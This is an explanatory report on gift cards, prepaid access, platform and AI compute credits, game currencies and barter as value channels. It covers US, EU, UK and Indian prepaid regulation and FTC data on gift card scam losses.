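# Gift cards, prepaid instruments, platform credits and barter as value channels outside regulated payments

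## What are these value channels, and how do they differ from ordinary payments?

A value channel is any means of storing value or passing it to someone else, whether or not the law treats it as a payment. Most people and firms use regulated services such as banks, card issuers and money transmitters (businesses that accept money, or a substitute for it, from one person and pass it to another). The operators of these services need a licence or registration and must check customers or report suspicious activity. Gift cards, prepaid cards, game currencies, prepaid cloud or AI credits, and barter (the direct exchange of goods or services without money) can serve some of the same purposes. These alternatives generally involve fewer checks than a bank account does, though several depend on a bank or money transmitter at one end.

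### One $100 purchase, four ways

A shop owner wants a Spanish version of an instruction manual and has $100 for the job. The simplest option is to hire a translator and pay by credit card. Her bank verified her identity before giving her the card, a check known as "know your customer" (KYC), and it keeps a record of the payment. If the translation never arrives, US rules require the card's issuer to investigate, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Credit and Debit Card Issuers’ Obligations when Consumers Dispute Transactions with Merchants* explains. The card company can sometimes reverse the charge, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) guide *How can I get a refund on a product or service*.

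She could also buy translation software with a $100 Amazon gift card. The card's issuer, which owes the holder whatever the balance stands for, now keeps the record. Amazon can see which account spent the card, but the person who bought it may have given no name. Under Amazon's (2025) terms, she cannot exchange the card for cash unless the law requires it, and Amazon takes no responsibility if somebody else spends it first. Amazon may also void the card without a refund if it suspects fraud or a breach of the terms, so the transaction can be undone, but the customer has little say in it.

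The third option is a compute credit, a prepaid or promotional balance that can be spent only on a provider's cloud computing or AI models. If she holds $100 of credit with OpenAI, she can have a model translate the manual, and the company deducts the cost from her balance. OpenAI keeps a record of the deduction and knows which account it came from. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) make all sales final unless the law says otherwise, and allow the company to suspend or terminate the balance. Translating the manual would probably use only part of the $100, and the rest normally expires a year after purchase.

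Or she could fix a bilingual neighbour's laptop in return for the translation. Nobody checks identities, and there is no record unless the two of them write one. No third party can reverse the swap. If the Spanish is bad, she can complain, withhold her half of the bargain or go to court. The "$100" is a guess here, since neither side has set a price.

### Cards, credits, currencies and swaps

US law groups gift cards and many similar balances under the name "prepaid access", meaning access to funds paid in advance that can be retrieved or transferred later through a card, code or similar device. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN, 2011) adopted the phrase to replace "stored value", partly because a card stores no value and only gives access to a balance recorded by someone else.

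A closed-loop instrument is prepaid value that the holder can spend only with one merchant or a defined group of merchants. A coffee chain's card is the usual example, but the definition in FinCEN's *Final Rule* (2011) also includes prepaid value for use on a college campus or a subway system. In questions and answers on the rule, the agency wrote that prepaid songs, phone minutes, games and software would probably count as closed-loop too.

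Keitel (2008), in *The Laws, Regulations, Guidelines, and Industry Practices That Protect Consumers*, describes open-loop instruments as usually issued by a financial institution and usable wherever merchants accept the card network whose logo they carry. Some can also be used to withdraw cash at ATMs. Open-loop cards accounted for about $3 billion of the $73 billion to $80 billion in US gift card sales that analysts estimated for 2006.

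Store gift cards and general-use prepaid cards are harder to tell apart than their names suggest. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.20 Requirements for gift cards and gift certificates*, a card with a shared logo that a cinema chain and a restaurant chain both agree to honour is still a store gift card. A shopping mall's card is a general-use prepaid card if it also carries a payment network's brand and so works at shops outside the mall.

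Platform credits are closed-loop balances inside an online service. Valve, which runs the games store Steam, lets users load money into a Steam Wallet and spend it on games, hardware and virtual items. The *Steam Subscriber Agreement* describes the wallet as "neither a bank account nor any kind of payment instrument". A user's balance plus spending may not exceed $2,000 in any 24 hours, which matches a threshold in US anti-money-laundering rules. Users cannot send wallet funds to one another, but they can trade certain virtual items, including ones they bought with those funds.

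Game currencies differ mostly in whether users can buy them with money and sell them for money. The CFPB's April 2024 report *Banking in video games and virtual worlds* uses the game League of Legends to show two of the designs. Players can buy the game's Riot Points with money but not its Blue Essence, and the publisher will not exchange either for money. In the virtual world Second Life, users can both buy Linden Dollars and sell them for US dollars on an official exchange.

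Compute credits are more restricted than most game currencies because they have no officially permitted resale. OpenAI prohibits any sale, gift or trade of its credits and does not regard a balance as a bank account or a means of payment. Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024) also forbid customers to transfer or sell credits, and customers who close an account lose any remaining credits. OpenAI also caps the balance according to the customer's usage and payment history, so a customer may not be able to load a large sum at once.

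Barter needs no issuer, but a bartered good can start to work as money if it becomes popular enough. In the virtual world Habbo Hotel, players began using plastic chairs, designed as furniture for virtual apartments, as currency. According to the CFPB, market prices came to be given in chairs. The chairs existed only on the operator's servers, so players who bartered with them still depended on a company, whereas two neighbours who swap a repair for a translation do not.

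### Claims on a private ledger

Apart from barter between two people, nearly all of these channels consist of claims on an issuer's private ledger. When a merchant emails a customer a gift card code that buys goods, the CFPB regulation explicitly treats the code as an "electronic promise" by that merchant.

These channels differ from bank deposits in what the company owes, though both are entries in a private company's books. A bank owes money and is supervised. Amazon owes eligible goods, and it decides at its own discretion which goods are eligible. OpenAI owes the use of the service for which it issued the credit. Under both Valve's and OpenAI's terms, a balance gives its holder no personal property right. If an issuer goes bankrupt, the holder is one of its creditors. Keitel notes that some US states give a failed retailer's gift card holders priority among the unsecured creditors, which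 suggests that holders in other states have no such priority.

An unredeemed gift card code is also a bearer claim, meaning that whoever holds the code can spend it. Military Consumer, a US government advice site for service members, compares gift cards to cash for this reason and warns that a scammer who has the card's number and PIN can take the money immediately.

Gift cards are comparable to cash, with a couple of differences. Unlike someone who hands over a banknote, a person who sends a code still knows it, so anyone buying one second-hand has to trust the seller not to spend it first. The issuer can also intervene after a card has changed hands, which nobody can do with a banknote. Some gift card companies now flag fraudulent transactions and freeze stolen balances, according to Military Consumer. Amazon also forbids anyone who tricked a purchaser out of a card from redeeming it, so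 the card formally belongs to its intended recipient. In practice, the first person to enter the code gets the balance unless Amazon notices in time.

An Amazon gift card stops being a bearer instrument once it is redeemed, because its value joins the balance of a particular Amazon account and Amazon does not allow transfers between accounts. Open-loop gift cards remain partly bearer instruments for longer, since a thief with the card details can try them at many merchants, but the holder can report a loss to the issuer. American Express asks a customer who reports a lost gift card for a name, address and card details, and for help with its investigation.

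### Funding, holding, transfer and exit

A balance has four stages. In funding, someone pays money or does work to receive the balance. In holding, it sits on the issuer's ledger, where it can expire, be stolen or be cancelled. In transfer, it moves to another person. In exit, the holder exchanges it for the issuer's goods, a different kind of balance, or money.

Holders usually lose the most value when they convert a balance into money. If the issuer won't buy the balance back, the holder needs a secondary market, where people other than the issuer handle resale. The share of face value lost in conversion is the conversion discount. Cashing out through the issuer can also involve a discount. In 2024, according to the CFPB, 100,000 units of the game platform Roblox's currency cost $1,000 to buy, while a creator who had earned the same number could withdraw them for $350, a discount of 65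 percent.

Regulation can apply at any one of these stages and not at the others. In Second Life, residents pay each other in Linden Dollars within the game. When they sell Linden Dollars for US dollars, the regulated rail is at the exit, because the balance is held by Tilia, a licensed money transmitter that belonged to Second Life's owner when the CFPB wrote. A withdrawal costs 5 percent, and the first one typically takes about 30 days. A compute credit bought with a bank card uses a regulated rail at the funding stage and none afterwards. A gift card bought with cash and spent on groceries may never use one.

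FinCEN built this separation into its rule. A prepaid product's legal status depends on what the product itself can do, regardless of what other products it can buy. Being able to reload a second card does not end a card's exemption, although the second card may fall under the rules if, for example, it works abroad. The agency was trying to avoid regulating low-risk products, and the choice is defensible on those grounds. But value can therefore begin in an exempt product and end in a regulated one, so a description of a channel as "unregulated" needs to specify the stage it refers to.

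### The channels compared

Terms differ from issuer to issuer, so the comparison works best with particular products.

| Channel | Transferability | Identity checks | Divisibility | Expiry | Range of goods | Issuer's power to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon gift card | Code passes easily until redemption; no transfer afterwards | Possible before redemption or purchase | Any amount up to the balance | None on current cards | Eligible goods on Amazon's US site | Can void without notice or refund on suspicion of a breach |
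| Open-loop gift card | Anyone with the card or its details can try to spend it | Depend on the card's features | Any amount up to the balance | Generally five years or more under US law | Merchants on the card network; sometimes cash | Companies running the card can freeze or end access |
| Valve's Steam Wallet | No transfer of funds; some virtual items can change hands | Personal account; payment details for card top-ups | Any listed price | Six months in Japan | Games, virtual items and hardware on Steam | Can end account access for breaches such as disguising one's location |
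| Game currency | Varies from none to open trading between players | Game account; more where players can cash out | Small units, though publishers often sell fixed bundles | Lasts no longer than the game | Items and services in the game | Publishers can ban an account and owe nothing |
| OpenAI compute credit | None | Account holder must be able to make contracts | Metered by use | One year | The service for which OpenAI issued it | Can revoke without refund after an attempted transfer |
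| Barter | Whatever the two parties agree | None unless a party asks | Poor | Goods spoil; offers lapse | Whatever the other party has | No issuer, though the other party can default |

Gift cards last a long time partly because the law requires it. The rule published in the Federal Register (2010) generally prohibits US sellers from issuing gift cards that expire within five years. AI companies' compute credits expire after one year, so they are a poor store of value even for someone who never wants to sell them.

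In practice, people transfer balances in ways that issuers' terms forbid. The CFPB found third-party sites selling currency from RuneScape and World of Warcraft for dollars, although neither game provides a technical interface for such sites. A contractual ban makes transfers riskier and more expensive, but whether it makes them rare depends on how closely the issuer monitors them and how much buyers want the balance.

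### Why the question arises for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, including tasks that earn or spend value. It has no legal identity, so it cannot pass an identity check as itself. This is an obstacle to opening a bank account, and a similar one applies to compute credit accounts. OpenAI's *Business Terms* require customers to be legally able to enter into contracts and, if they sign for an entity, to have authority to bind it, so an account on those terms needs a person or company behind it.

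Neither a gift card code nor a swapped service inherently depends on who the holder is, so both look like ways around this. A gift card code only partly works for an agent, because spending it at Amazon requires an Amazon account, and Amazon reserves the right to demand further proof of identity before it applies the card.

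## Which rules apply, and where do the exemptions end?

Amazon's terms allow it to ask for proof of identity, but US anti-money-laundering law does not require it to ask as long as each card stays under a set value. This exemption comes from the Prepaid Access Rule, which FinCEN issued in July 2011 and which covers store cards, phone cards and many platform balances. Other countries exempt similar products but use different criteria. The US exemption depends mostly on the dollar value of each card, the EU's on how wide the network of shops is and how much money passes through it, and India's on whether anyone besides the issuer accepts the card.

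### How the US rule sorts prepaid products

US law groups money transmitters, cheque cashers, currency dealers and similar firms as "money services businesses". Before 2011, companies dealing in prepaid balances belonged to this group but had fewer duties than the rest. They had to run an anti-money-laundering programme and report large cash transactions. They did not have to register or report suspicious activity, because FinCEN had postponed those duties in 1999, while the industry was young. Congress ordered new regulations in 2009. FinCEN published its draft a year later and received 76 comment letters, 45 of which discussed closed-loop products.

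Most duties in the final rule apply to a "prepaid program", which the US Code of Federal Regulations defines as an arrangement in which one or more persons acting together provide prepaid access. That definition alone would cover every coffee-shop gift card, but a list of exceptions excludes most products.

| Product | Stays outside the definition when |
|---|---|
| Closed-loop card, code or balance | No more than $2,000 is associated with one device on any day |
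| Open-loop card | Its value and its daily loads, spending and withdrawals stay within $1,000, and it allows no international use, no transfers between users and no reloading from outside a bank |
| Payroll card | It has none of the same three features, whatever its value |
| Government benefits card | Always |
| Card for pre-tax health or dependent-care accounts | Always |

The text in force in June 2026 still has the dollar figures of 2011, so inflation has tightened the exemptions a little every year.

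The $2,000 limit on closed-loop products applies to everything that passes through a card in a day, which can be more than the balance at any moment. In FinCEN's example, a card starts the day with $1,500, and the holder spends $1,000 and then adds $600. The balance never rises above $1,500, but $2,100 has been associated with the card that day, so the exemption no longer applies.

Below that limit, closed-loop products remain exempt even if they can be used abroad or transferred to another person. FinCEN's draft would have covered store cards with either feature, but the agency dropped that provision after retailers objected. A prepaid phone card that works abroad is therefore exempt if it buys only phone service.

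The group of merchants can also be fairly large. According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions regarding Prepaid Access* (2016), unaffiliated businesses can jointly offer a closed-loop card. The agency's example is an entertainment company that sells a family weekend covering theme park tickets, lodging, meals and travel from several partners. Buyers must be able to find out which merchants take part, though a public website is enough. A card also remains closed-loop if it allows small cash refunds. California requires retailers to pay out leftover balances under $10, and a chain can apply the highest such state limit everywhere it operates.

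Open-loop products have to meet stricter conditions. A $500 card with a network logo falls under the rule if its holder can spend it at foreign merchants, even online. The holder's location doesn't matter, so a tourist in Rome can use an exempt card to buy from a US website. Topping up at a shop till counts as reloading from outside a bank, even if the customer pays by credit card.

### Who has to check the buyer?

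The companies behind a prepaid program must choose one of themselves as its "provider". The provider must register with FinCEN, run an anti-money-laundering program and report suspicious activity. It must also have access to each customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number for five years after the card is last used. If nobody registers, FinCEN treats the company with the most control over the prepaid program as the provider, and the power to freeze cards is one sign of control. A bank cannot be the provider because it already has duties under the same body of law.

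Shops have duties only if they count as "sellers". A shop becomes a seller if it offers cards from a prepaid program that customers can use before anyone has verified their identity. It also becomes one if it sells more than $10,000 of prepaid access to one person in one day and has no policies "reasonably adapted" to prevent such sales. Closed-loop cards that are otherwise exempt count toward the $10,000. Sellers must identify customers, keep the details for five years and report suspicious activity, but FinCEN does not require them to register.

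In practice the $10,000 test is fairly lenient. By 2016 some retailers were asking for social security or driver's licence numbers with every card they sold. FinCEN replied that it had never intended this. It expected a shop to have an internal policy, tell the relevant staff about it and monitor sales in ways that suited its size. A single sale above $10,000 does not prove that a shop's policy was inadequate. Sales to distributors do not count, however large.

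When a shop sells a customer one of its own $500 gift cards, nobody has a duty under the rule to learn the customer's name. The card is closed-loop and well under $2,000, so there is no prepaid program and no provider. If the card allows reloading, the customer could add another $1,500 that day and this would still be true. A $500 card with a Visa logo would also be exempt unless it worked at merchants outside the US, allowed transfers or could be topped up at a till. Any one of those features would require the companies behind the card to identify the customer.

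The same customer might buy ten of the $500 store cards. FinCEN confirmed in 2011 that the $2,000 limit applies to each device and that nobody has to add up separate cards bought by the same person, so all ten cards are exempt. Their $5,000 total is half the amount that could make the shop a seller. The twenty-first card would take the customer past $10,000, but even then a shop with a reasonable policy might have no further duties under the rule. The test applies to each seller separately, so purchases at different retailers are not combined. If the customer paid more than $10,000 in cash, the shop would have to report it, but that duty applies to any business.

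### Is a store card really low risk?

Money launderers usually have to get illicit money into the financial system, move it around to hide its origin, and bring it back in a form that looks legitimate. FinCEN concluded that store cards were a poor tool for all three steps. Holders can use a card only to buy goods or services from known merchants, so moving large sums this way is slow. Retailers told the agency that most cards were worth $500 or less and that holders could not turn them into cash, apart from trivial refunds. They described the cards as a way to sell goods in advance.

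Law enforcement agencies were more concerned, pointing to how easily people could obtain prepaid products and to the anonymity of some of them, mainly closed-loop ones. They warned that criminals could use store balances in very large amounts to launder money through merchandise, especially consumer electronics. FinCEN compromised on a $2,000 limit, which left room for most of the store credit that furniture shops said they issued when customers returned expensive items. The agency also thought the limit would hinder anyone trying to move "significant amounts of value" outside the rules.

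I'd be wary of that last claim, as the law enforcement warning was about large totals and the limit applies to single cards.

 

Twenty-five $2,000 cards hold $50,000, and each card is exempt. Only the effort involved and the $10,000 test for sellers limit how much someone can put on exempt cards. The effort was considerable when people had to buy plastic cards at a till and spend each one in a shop, but it is much smaller for emailed codes, which software can store and enter by the hundred. The $10,000 test depends on staff recognising a returning customer whose name they are not required to record.

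There is still a good argument for setting the limit per card, because a limit per person would require shops to identify each customer, even one buying a $25 coffee card. FinCEN's view of the risk seems right for someone who buys one or two cards. Its reasoning does not show that the view also holds for someone with several hundred, and much of the supporting evidence came from retailers who wanted the exemption.

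### What did FinCEN decide about resale?

FinCEN's view also assumed that holders could not easily turn a store card into money. In October 2012, lawyers for a company that traded unwanted gift cards online asked the agency how such a market affected the cards' legal status. The company bought closed-loop cards from consumers at a discount and resold them at a smaller discount, directly or through retailers. Sometimes a retailer replaced the unwanted card with one of its own.

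FinCEN concluded in its *Administrative Ruling on Application of the Prepaid Access Rule* (FIN-2013-R003, 2013) that resale does not end a card's closed-loop status. It reasoned that a secondary market generally does not change the nature of a product or the duties of the company that first provided it. A card that was exempt when the retailer issued it therefore remains exempt even if its holder sells it.

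The company had also asked whether its purchases counted as transfers between users within a prepaid program. FinCEN said they did not, reasoning that people use resellers because the program offers no way to transfer a balance. This made little difference to ordinary store cards, because transfers do not end the closed-loop exemption, though they do matter for open-loop and payroll cards.

The ruling is sensible from a retailer's point of view. Without it, a coffee chain might have had to start identifying its customers because a stranger had set up a resale website. But FinCEN did not discuss whether resale made the cards riskier. Once a holder can sell a card for money, the argument that store cards are hard to cash out depends on how far below face value the card sells.

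The ruling also leaves open whether some gift card resale is regulated. FinCEN relied on facts supplied by the company, including that it never exchanged closed-loop cards for general-purpose ones, and FinCEN reserved the right to decide differently if those facts changed or proved incomplete. The company had asked about the status of the cards, and FinCEN did not rule on whether a reseller could itself be a money transmitter.

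### When does exchanging cards become money transmission?

The eCFR defines a money transmitter as a person who accepts currency, funds or "other value that substitutes for currency" from one person and transmits it to another person or place by any means. A money transmitter can be a money services business whatever amount it handles, while currency dealers and cheque cashers qualify only when they handle more than $1,000 for a customer in a day. People who transmit money infrequently and not for profit are outside the category.

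The definition does not settle whether a store card substitutes for currency. A popular code that strangers accept as payment looks much more like money than a card that buys only coffee. The regulation leaves the classification of a business to "facts and circumstances". It also exempts anyone who *only* provides prepaid access, which protects an ordinary retailer but not a firm that also moves value in some other way.

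A dealer who buys a $500 card for $400 and later sells it for $450 is probably just trading, since the purchase and the sale have separate terms. If a customer instead handed over the card and told the dealer to pay its value to someone else, the business would look much more like money transmission.

A business that exchanges cards for cryptocurrency has a weaker claim to an exemption than the card trader. If a customer trades the code of a $500 store card for cryptocurrency, the card is still closed-loop by the reasoning of the 2013 ruling, and the retailer still has no duty to identify anyone. But the customer can now send almost anywhere value that could previously be spent only at one shop. FinCEN's virtual currency guidance treats such cryptocurrency as a substitute for currency, so a business that accepts and transmits it is generally a money transmitter.

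The exchange would then have the usual duties of a money services business. The Federal Register (2011) lists a written anti-money-laundering programme, reports of large cash transactions and suspicious activity, the keeping of certain records and, for most such businesses, registration. The card's low value would not exempt the exchange, and neither would the 2013 ruling, which concerned a company that dealt in closed-loop cards. US authorities have already taken action against exchanges of this kind.

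### How does the EU treat the same cards?

EU law deals separately with whether an issuer needs a payments licence and whether it must identify its customers. The licensing rules in December 2026 are still those of the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) of 2015. It excludes instruments that work only within a limited network of shops or buy only a very limited range of goods.

PSD2 sets no maximum value for a card within a limited network, so a €500 card for one chain of shops needs no licence, and neither do ten such cards. Once payments under the exclusion exceed €1 million over twelve months, the issuer must notify its national authority, which then assesses whether the exclusion applies. The advantage over the US approach is that a regulator learns of large programmes, although the notification does not identify the cardholders.

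Some member states have interpreted "limited" more strictly than others, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation*. The European Banking Authority issued guidelines in 2022, but they did not solve the problem. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), some companies still rely on the exclusion while handling substantial volumes for large numbers of customers.

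The proposed Payment Services Regulation would keep the exclusion but narrow it. Its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, state that one instrument should not work in several limited networks or buy an unlimited range of goods. The number and location of places that accept it would also matter, a change the law firm Freshfields highlights. Cards that work at a list of merchants should lose the exclusion, on the grounds that such lists tend to grow.

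Under FinCEN's position, a public list of unaffiliated merchants can help a card qualify as closed-loop. The proposed EU regulation takes close to the opposite approach, so a gift card for thirty unrelated brands could be exempt in the US and need a licensed issuer in the EU. The regulation would also make clear that prepaid cards count as payment instruments even without the holder's name on them. A companion directive would bring electronic money firms under the same licensing system as other payment institutions, according to the Council of the EU's *Council's position in view of the adoption of the proposal* (2026).

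None of this is law yet. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A committee of the European Parliament approved the regulation on 1 December, and *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) dates the final vote to 14 December. The law would enter into force twenty days after publication (Arthur Cox, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*).

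The Portugal Brief reports that most of the regulation would apply 21 months after that. *Ue*, a report by the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, gives a range of 18 to 21 months from publication. Either way, PSD2's version of the exclusion will probably last until at least the second half of 2028.

Prepaid value usually counts as electronic money if businesses other than the issuer accept it, and the issuer must then normally identify customers. The current EU anti-money-laundering directive lets member states waive this requirement for low-risk products that hold no more than €150, but not for online payments above €50. From 10 July 2027, the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will replace these national options with common conditions. Supervisors will be able to waive some checks for cards that hold up to €150, cannot be reloaded and cannot be exchanged for cash or cryptocurrency.

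The ban on exchange addresses a risk that FinCEN's closed-loop exemption does not. But it concerns what the card itself permits, so it may not affect a holder who sells the code to a stranger. It also does not affect store cards within a limited network, because they are not electronic money. Oddly, an anonymous buyer may therefore be able to get a €500 card for one chain of shops but not a €200 card accepted at many different chains.

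### The UK and India

The UK wrote the EU's limited-network exclusion into its Payment Services Regulations 2017, including the €1 million threshold. Issuers notify the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. The UK also adopted the EU's €150 and €50 limits for electronic money in 2020. Because the UK has left the EU, the new regulation's narrower exclusion will not apply there unless the UK copies it. If it doesn't, a card accepted at many shops could be exempt in the UK but regulated in the EU.

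India is much stricter about where an exempt instrument can be used. The Reserve Bank of India's 2021 Master Directions on prepaid payment instruments define a closed-system instrument as one that buys goods and services only from the company that issued it and cannot be used to withdraw cash. Such an instrument is not a payment system and needs no authorisation from the central bank, whatever its value. An issuer generally needs authorisation if its card works at other companies. The theme park company's weekend card, which FinCEN would exempt up to $2,000, would probably fail the Indian test because the hotels and restaurants belong to other firms.

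The Indian directions also dealt with the problem of many small cards. They capped each regulated gift card at 10,000 rupees, a little over $100, and barred reloading and cash withdrawals. Issuers had to keep identity details for purchasers and set a risk-based limit on how many cards one customer could have. The US rule has no such limit per person, and issuers in India can apply one only because they know who is buying. The limit does not apply to closed-system cards, so an Indian shop can still sell any number of its own cards to the same customer without the central bank's authorisation.

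## How do scammers use gift and prepaid cards, and how much do victims lose?

In 2024, Americans who reported paying a scammer with gift or reload cards lost an average of about $5,200. That is well below the $10,000 a day at which a US shop may have to identify a buyer. Identifying the buyer would not have revealed much anyway, because the buyer is the victim, and nobody identifies the person who receives the card numbers.

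### Why impostors ask for card numbers

Scammers get gift card payments mostly through impostor scams, in which they pretend to be someone the victim trusts or fears. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, reports to Congress each year on fraud against people aged 60 and over. In its report *Protecting Older Consumers 2024-2025* (2025), gift cards were the payment method people in this age group named most often when the scammer had posed as a government official, a technical support worker, a love interest, or a relative or friend.

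A caller might tell the victim that she owes tax, that her computer has a virus or that her grandson is in jail. An earlier FTC analysis found that, whatever the story, the victim goes to a shop, buys physical gift cards and gives the caller the PINs. Some callers claim to work for the FTC, and victims of that scam have told the agency's staff that threats of legal action made them act before they could consult anyone.

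Card numbers suit this kind of crime because the victim can read them aloud or send a photo during the call, and a scammer on another continent has the full value within seconds. The victim doesn't need to open an account or learn a new app, and a nearby supermarket probably sells the cards.

A bank transfer can be just as quick, but it needs a destination account in somebody's name. That person may be an accomplice or another victim, but investigators at least have somewhere to start. A gift card number has no payee. The issuer may see which account redeems it, but that account could belong to someone who bought the card second-hand in good faith.

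The victim also has little chance of reversing the payment. If she bought the cards with a credit card, her dispute is weak because the shop sold her what she asked for. The FTC's *Avoiding and Reporting Gift Card Scams* (2023) advises victims to keep the card and receipt and ask the gift card company for their money back. A refund depends on the company finding some of the balance unspent. A committee that worked with card sellers and brands wrote in the FTC's *Open Letter On Gift Card Scams Against Older Adults* that scammers can spend or sell a card before the victim knows anything is wrong.

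Impostors also ask for open-loop cards and for reload products such as MoneyPak, which are numbers sold at tills for adding money to an existing prepaid card. A reload product can be worth more to a scammer than a store card because the money goes onto a card that many merchants accept. But the US prepaid rule covers open-loop cards that can be reloaded this way, so the scammer needs a card in somebody's name, which may be stolen. The FTC counts gift cards and reload products together, so readers cannot tell from its figures which scammers prefer.

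### Card draining and the Liao case

In card draining, which involves no phone call, a thief takes unsold cards from a shop, records their details and puts them back on display. The cards are worth nothing until a customer pays to activate them, and the thief then spends the balance. *Gift Card Draining Fraud Could Diminish Holiday Cheer* (Grant, 2025) describes shoppers who load money onto a card and learn later that the money disappeared before the recipient could use it.

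One person can handle thousands of stolen gift cards, as a federal case in Florida shows. On 17 October 2023 a police officer in Ocala watched Donghui Liao put gift cards from a shoulder bag onto a retailer's display and hide others in the bag. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) investigated with the local police. According to ICE's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Gift Card Fraud Scheme*, 71 of the cards he had put on the shelves showed signs of tampering, and his vehicle contained another 6,032 stolen cards. Store cameras had recorded him doing the same thing in Ohio, Georgia, North Carolina and Florida. Liao pleaded guilty to possessing the cards, an offence that carries up to ten years in prison.

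The cards in the vehicle represented a potential loss of $1.886 million, or about $313 each. This assumes that customers would have bought and activated every card, but shops might have found some first, and others might never have sold. The potential loss equals almost 1 percent of what Americans reported paying scammers by gift or reload card that year.

Estimates of total losses from card draining are rough. ICE puts them at hundreds of millions of dollars, potentially billions, but does not explain how it arrived at that range. Money Talks News' *Gift Card Scheme Took an Estimated $14 Million From Shoppers in Texas* (2026) gives an estimate for 2025. Texas has about 9 percent of the US population, so the same rate nationwide would mean losses of around $155 million a year. That is slightly below the bottom of ICE's range, although ICE does not say whether its range covers a single year.

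### Cards bought with stolen accounts

Thieves also buy gift cards with stolen credit card details or through hijacked shopping accounts. The gift card is genuine, and its balance may remain available after the bank has blocked the stolen credit card. Other prepaid goods work the same way, including gift subscriptions to AI services. The account holder can usually dispute the charge, so the retailer or the bank often bears the loss.

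| Crime | What the victim does | Who usually loses the money | Place in the FTC's gift card figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor scam | Buys cards and gives away the numbers | The buyer | Included if the victim files a report and names the payment method |
| Card draining | Buys a card that a thief has tampered with | The buyer or recipient, unless a company refunds them | Probably missing in most cases, since the victim did not pay a scammer |
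| Purchase with a stolen account | Nothing | The retailer or bank, if the account holder disputes the charge | Missing; may appear under identity theft |

The FTC's figures mainly measure the impostor scams, though news reports often call all of this "gift card fraud" and apply the figures to it.

### How much do victims report losing?

The FTC's data come from Consumer Sentinel, a database of reports from the public, government agencies, companies and consumer groups. Nobody verifies the reports. The 2023 figures below come from the *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2023* (2024) and the 2024 figures from the *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025). The last two columns show 2024 losses per report and as a share of the $12.54 billion that people reported losing to all fraud.

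| Payment method | Reports, 2023 | Losses, 2023 | Reports, 2024 | Losses, 2024 | Mean per report, 2024 | Share of all reported losses, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift or reload card | 41,632 | $217 million | 41,120 | $212 million | $5,200 | 1.7% |
| Bank transfer or payment | 51,221 | $1,860 million | 47,336 | $2,089 million | $44,100 | 16.7% |
| Cryptocurrency | 47,537 | $1,409 million | 46,899 | $1,417 million | $30,200 | 11.3% |
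| Credit card | 114,348 | $246 million | 108,881 | $275 million | $2,500 | 2.2% |

The 1.7 percent share understates how much scammers rely on gift cards, because only 18 percent of the 2024 fraud reports named a payment method. Gift and reload cards make up 3.9 percent of the roughly $5.4 billion lost in the reports that did, but they still rank eighth of ten payment methods by value, ahead of only debit cards and money orders.

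Reports with no loss don't seem to distort the means. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City analysed the individual reports, counting only those with a loss, and found 2024 averages of $44,000 for bank transfers and $30,000 for cryptocurrency, almost the same as in the table. A few very large losses probably raise all the means, so most people who paid with gift cards may have lost less than $5,200.

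Reported fraud losses rose to $15.9 billion in 2025, across 3 million reports. Victims again lost the most money through bank payments, followed by cryptocurrency, according to *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to a congressional committee. *New FBI Report*, from AARP, an organisation for older Americans, puts combined losses through those two methods at more than $4 billion.

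The FTC's most recent data book covers 2024, according to Business Law Today's *Consumer Sentinel Data as a Business Law Tool*. FTC figures reported by the market research firm eMarketer put gift card losses at $198.8 million in the first three quarters of 2025, up 26 percent from $158.4 million in the same period of 2024. If losses in the last quarter only matched those of 2024, the total for 2025 would be about $250 million, or 1.6 percent of all reported losses.

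Some outlets have attached the 2024 figures to the wrong year. *Gift Card Scams Cost Americans $212 Million*, from the Illinois radio station WROK, dates the 41,000 reports and $212 million in losses to 2025. It also gives $199 million for the first three quarters of 2025, which would leave only $13 million for the quarter that includes Christmas.

### Why did gift cards lose their lead?

Gift cards used to be the payment method that fraud victims reported most often. In 2021, about one in four people who reported losing money to fraud mentioned a gift card, according to the FTC's *Scammers prefer gift cards, but not just any card will do*. By 2024, gift and reload cards appeared in about one in twelve of the reports that named a payment method. The two shares may be calculated slightly differently, but that wouldn't explain such a large drop. eMarketer still describes gift cards as the most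 reported method, although more than twice as many people named credit cards as gift and reload cards in 2024.

Gift card losses have grown in dollars, but losses through other payment methods have grown faster. According to the FTC, people reported spending nearly $245 million in total on gift cards for scammers from 2018 to 2020, and almost as much in 2024 alone.

Scammers also have more alternatives than they used to. The Kansas City Fed found that the use of gift and reload cards in business and government impostor scams fell sharply between 2020 and 2024, while bank transfers, cryptocurrency and payment apps became more common. Its economists suggest that the spread of Bitcoin ATMs and the popularity of payment apps may be responsible. Bitcoin ATMs turn cash into cryptocurrency, and a caller can direct a victim to one much as he would to a rack of gift cards. Retailers' limits on card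 sales may also have contributed.

The gap in value has a simpler cause, which is that each card holds so little. Even at $500 a card, a victim would have to buy 89 of them to match the average loss by bank transfer. She would probably have to visit several shops and read out 89 numbers, and any cashier might ask what the cards were for.

Much of the recent growth in losses has come from frauds for which gift cards are poorly suited. Investment scams cost people $5.7 billion in 2024, more than any other category in the FTC's data. Victims of these scams believe they are buying an asset, and a request for gift cards would make many of them suspicious. Rijo (2026) reports in *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* that people over 60 lost $1.06 billion to investment scams in 2025, a rise of 42 percent.

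Impostors have also changed their stories. Many now pose as a bank, warn victims that their savings are in danger, and tell them to protect the money by transferring it or feeding cash into a Bitcoin ATM. A few such payments can empty a retirement account. In the FTC's 2024 data, losses above $100,000 made up 5 percent of older people's loss reports but 68 percent of the money they reported losing.

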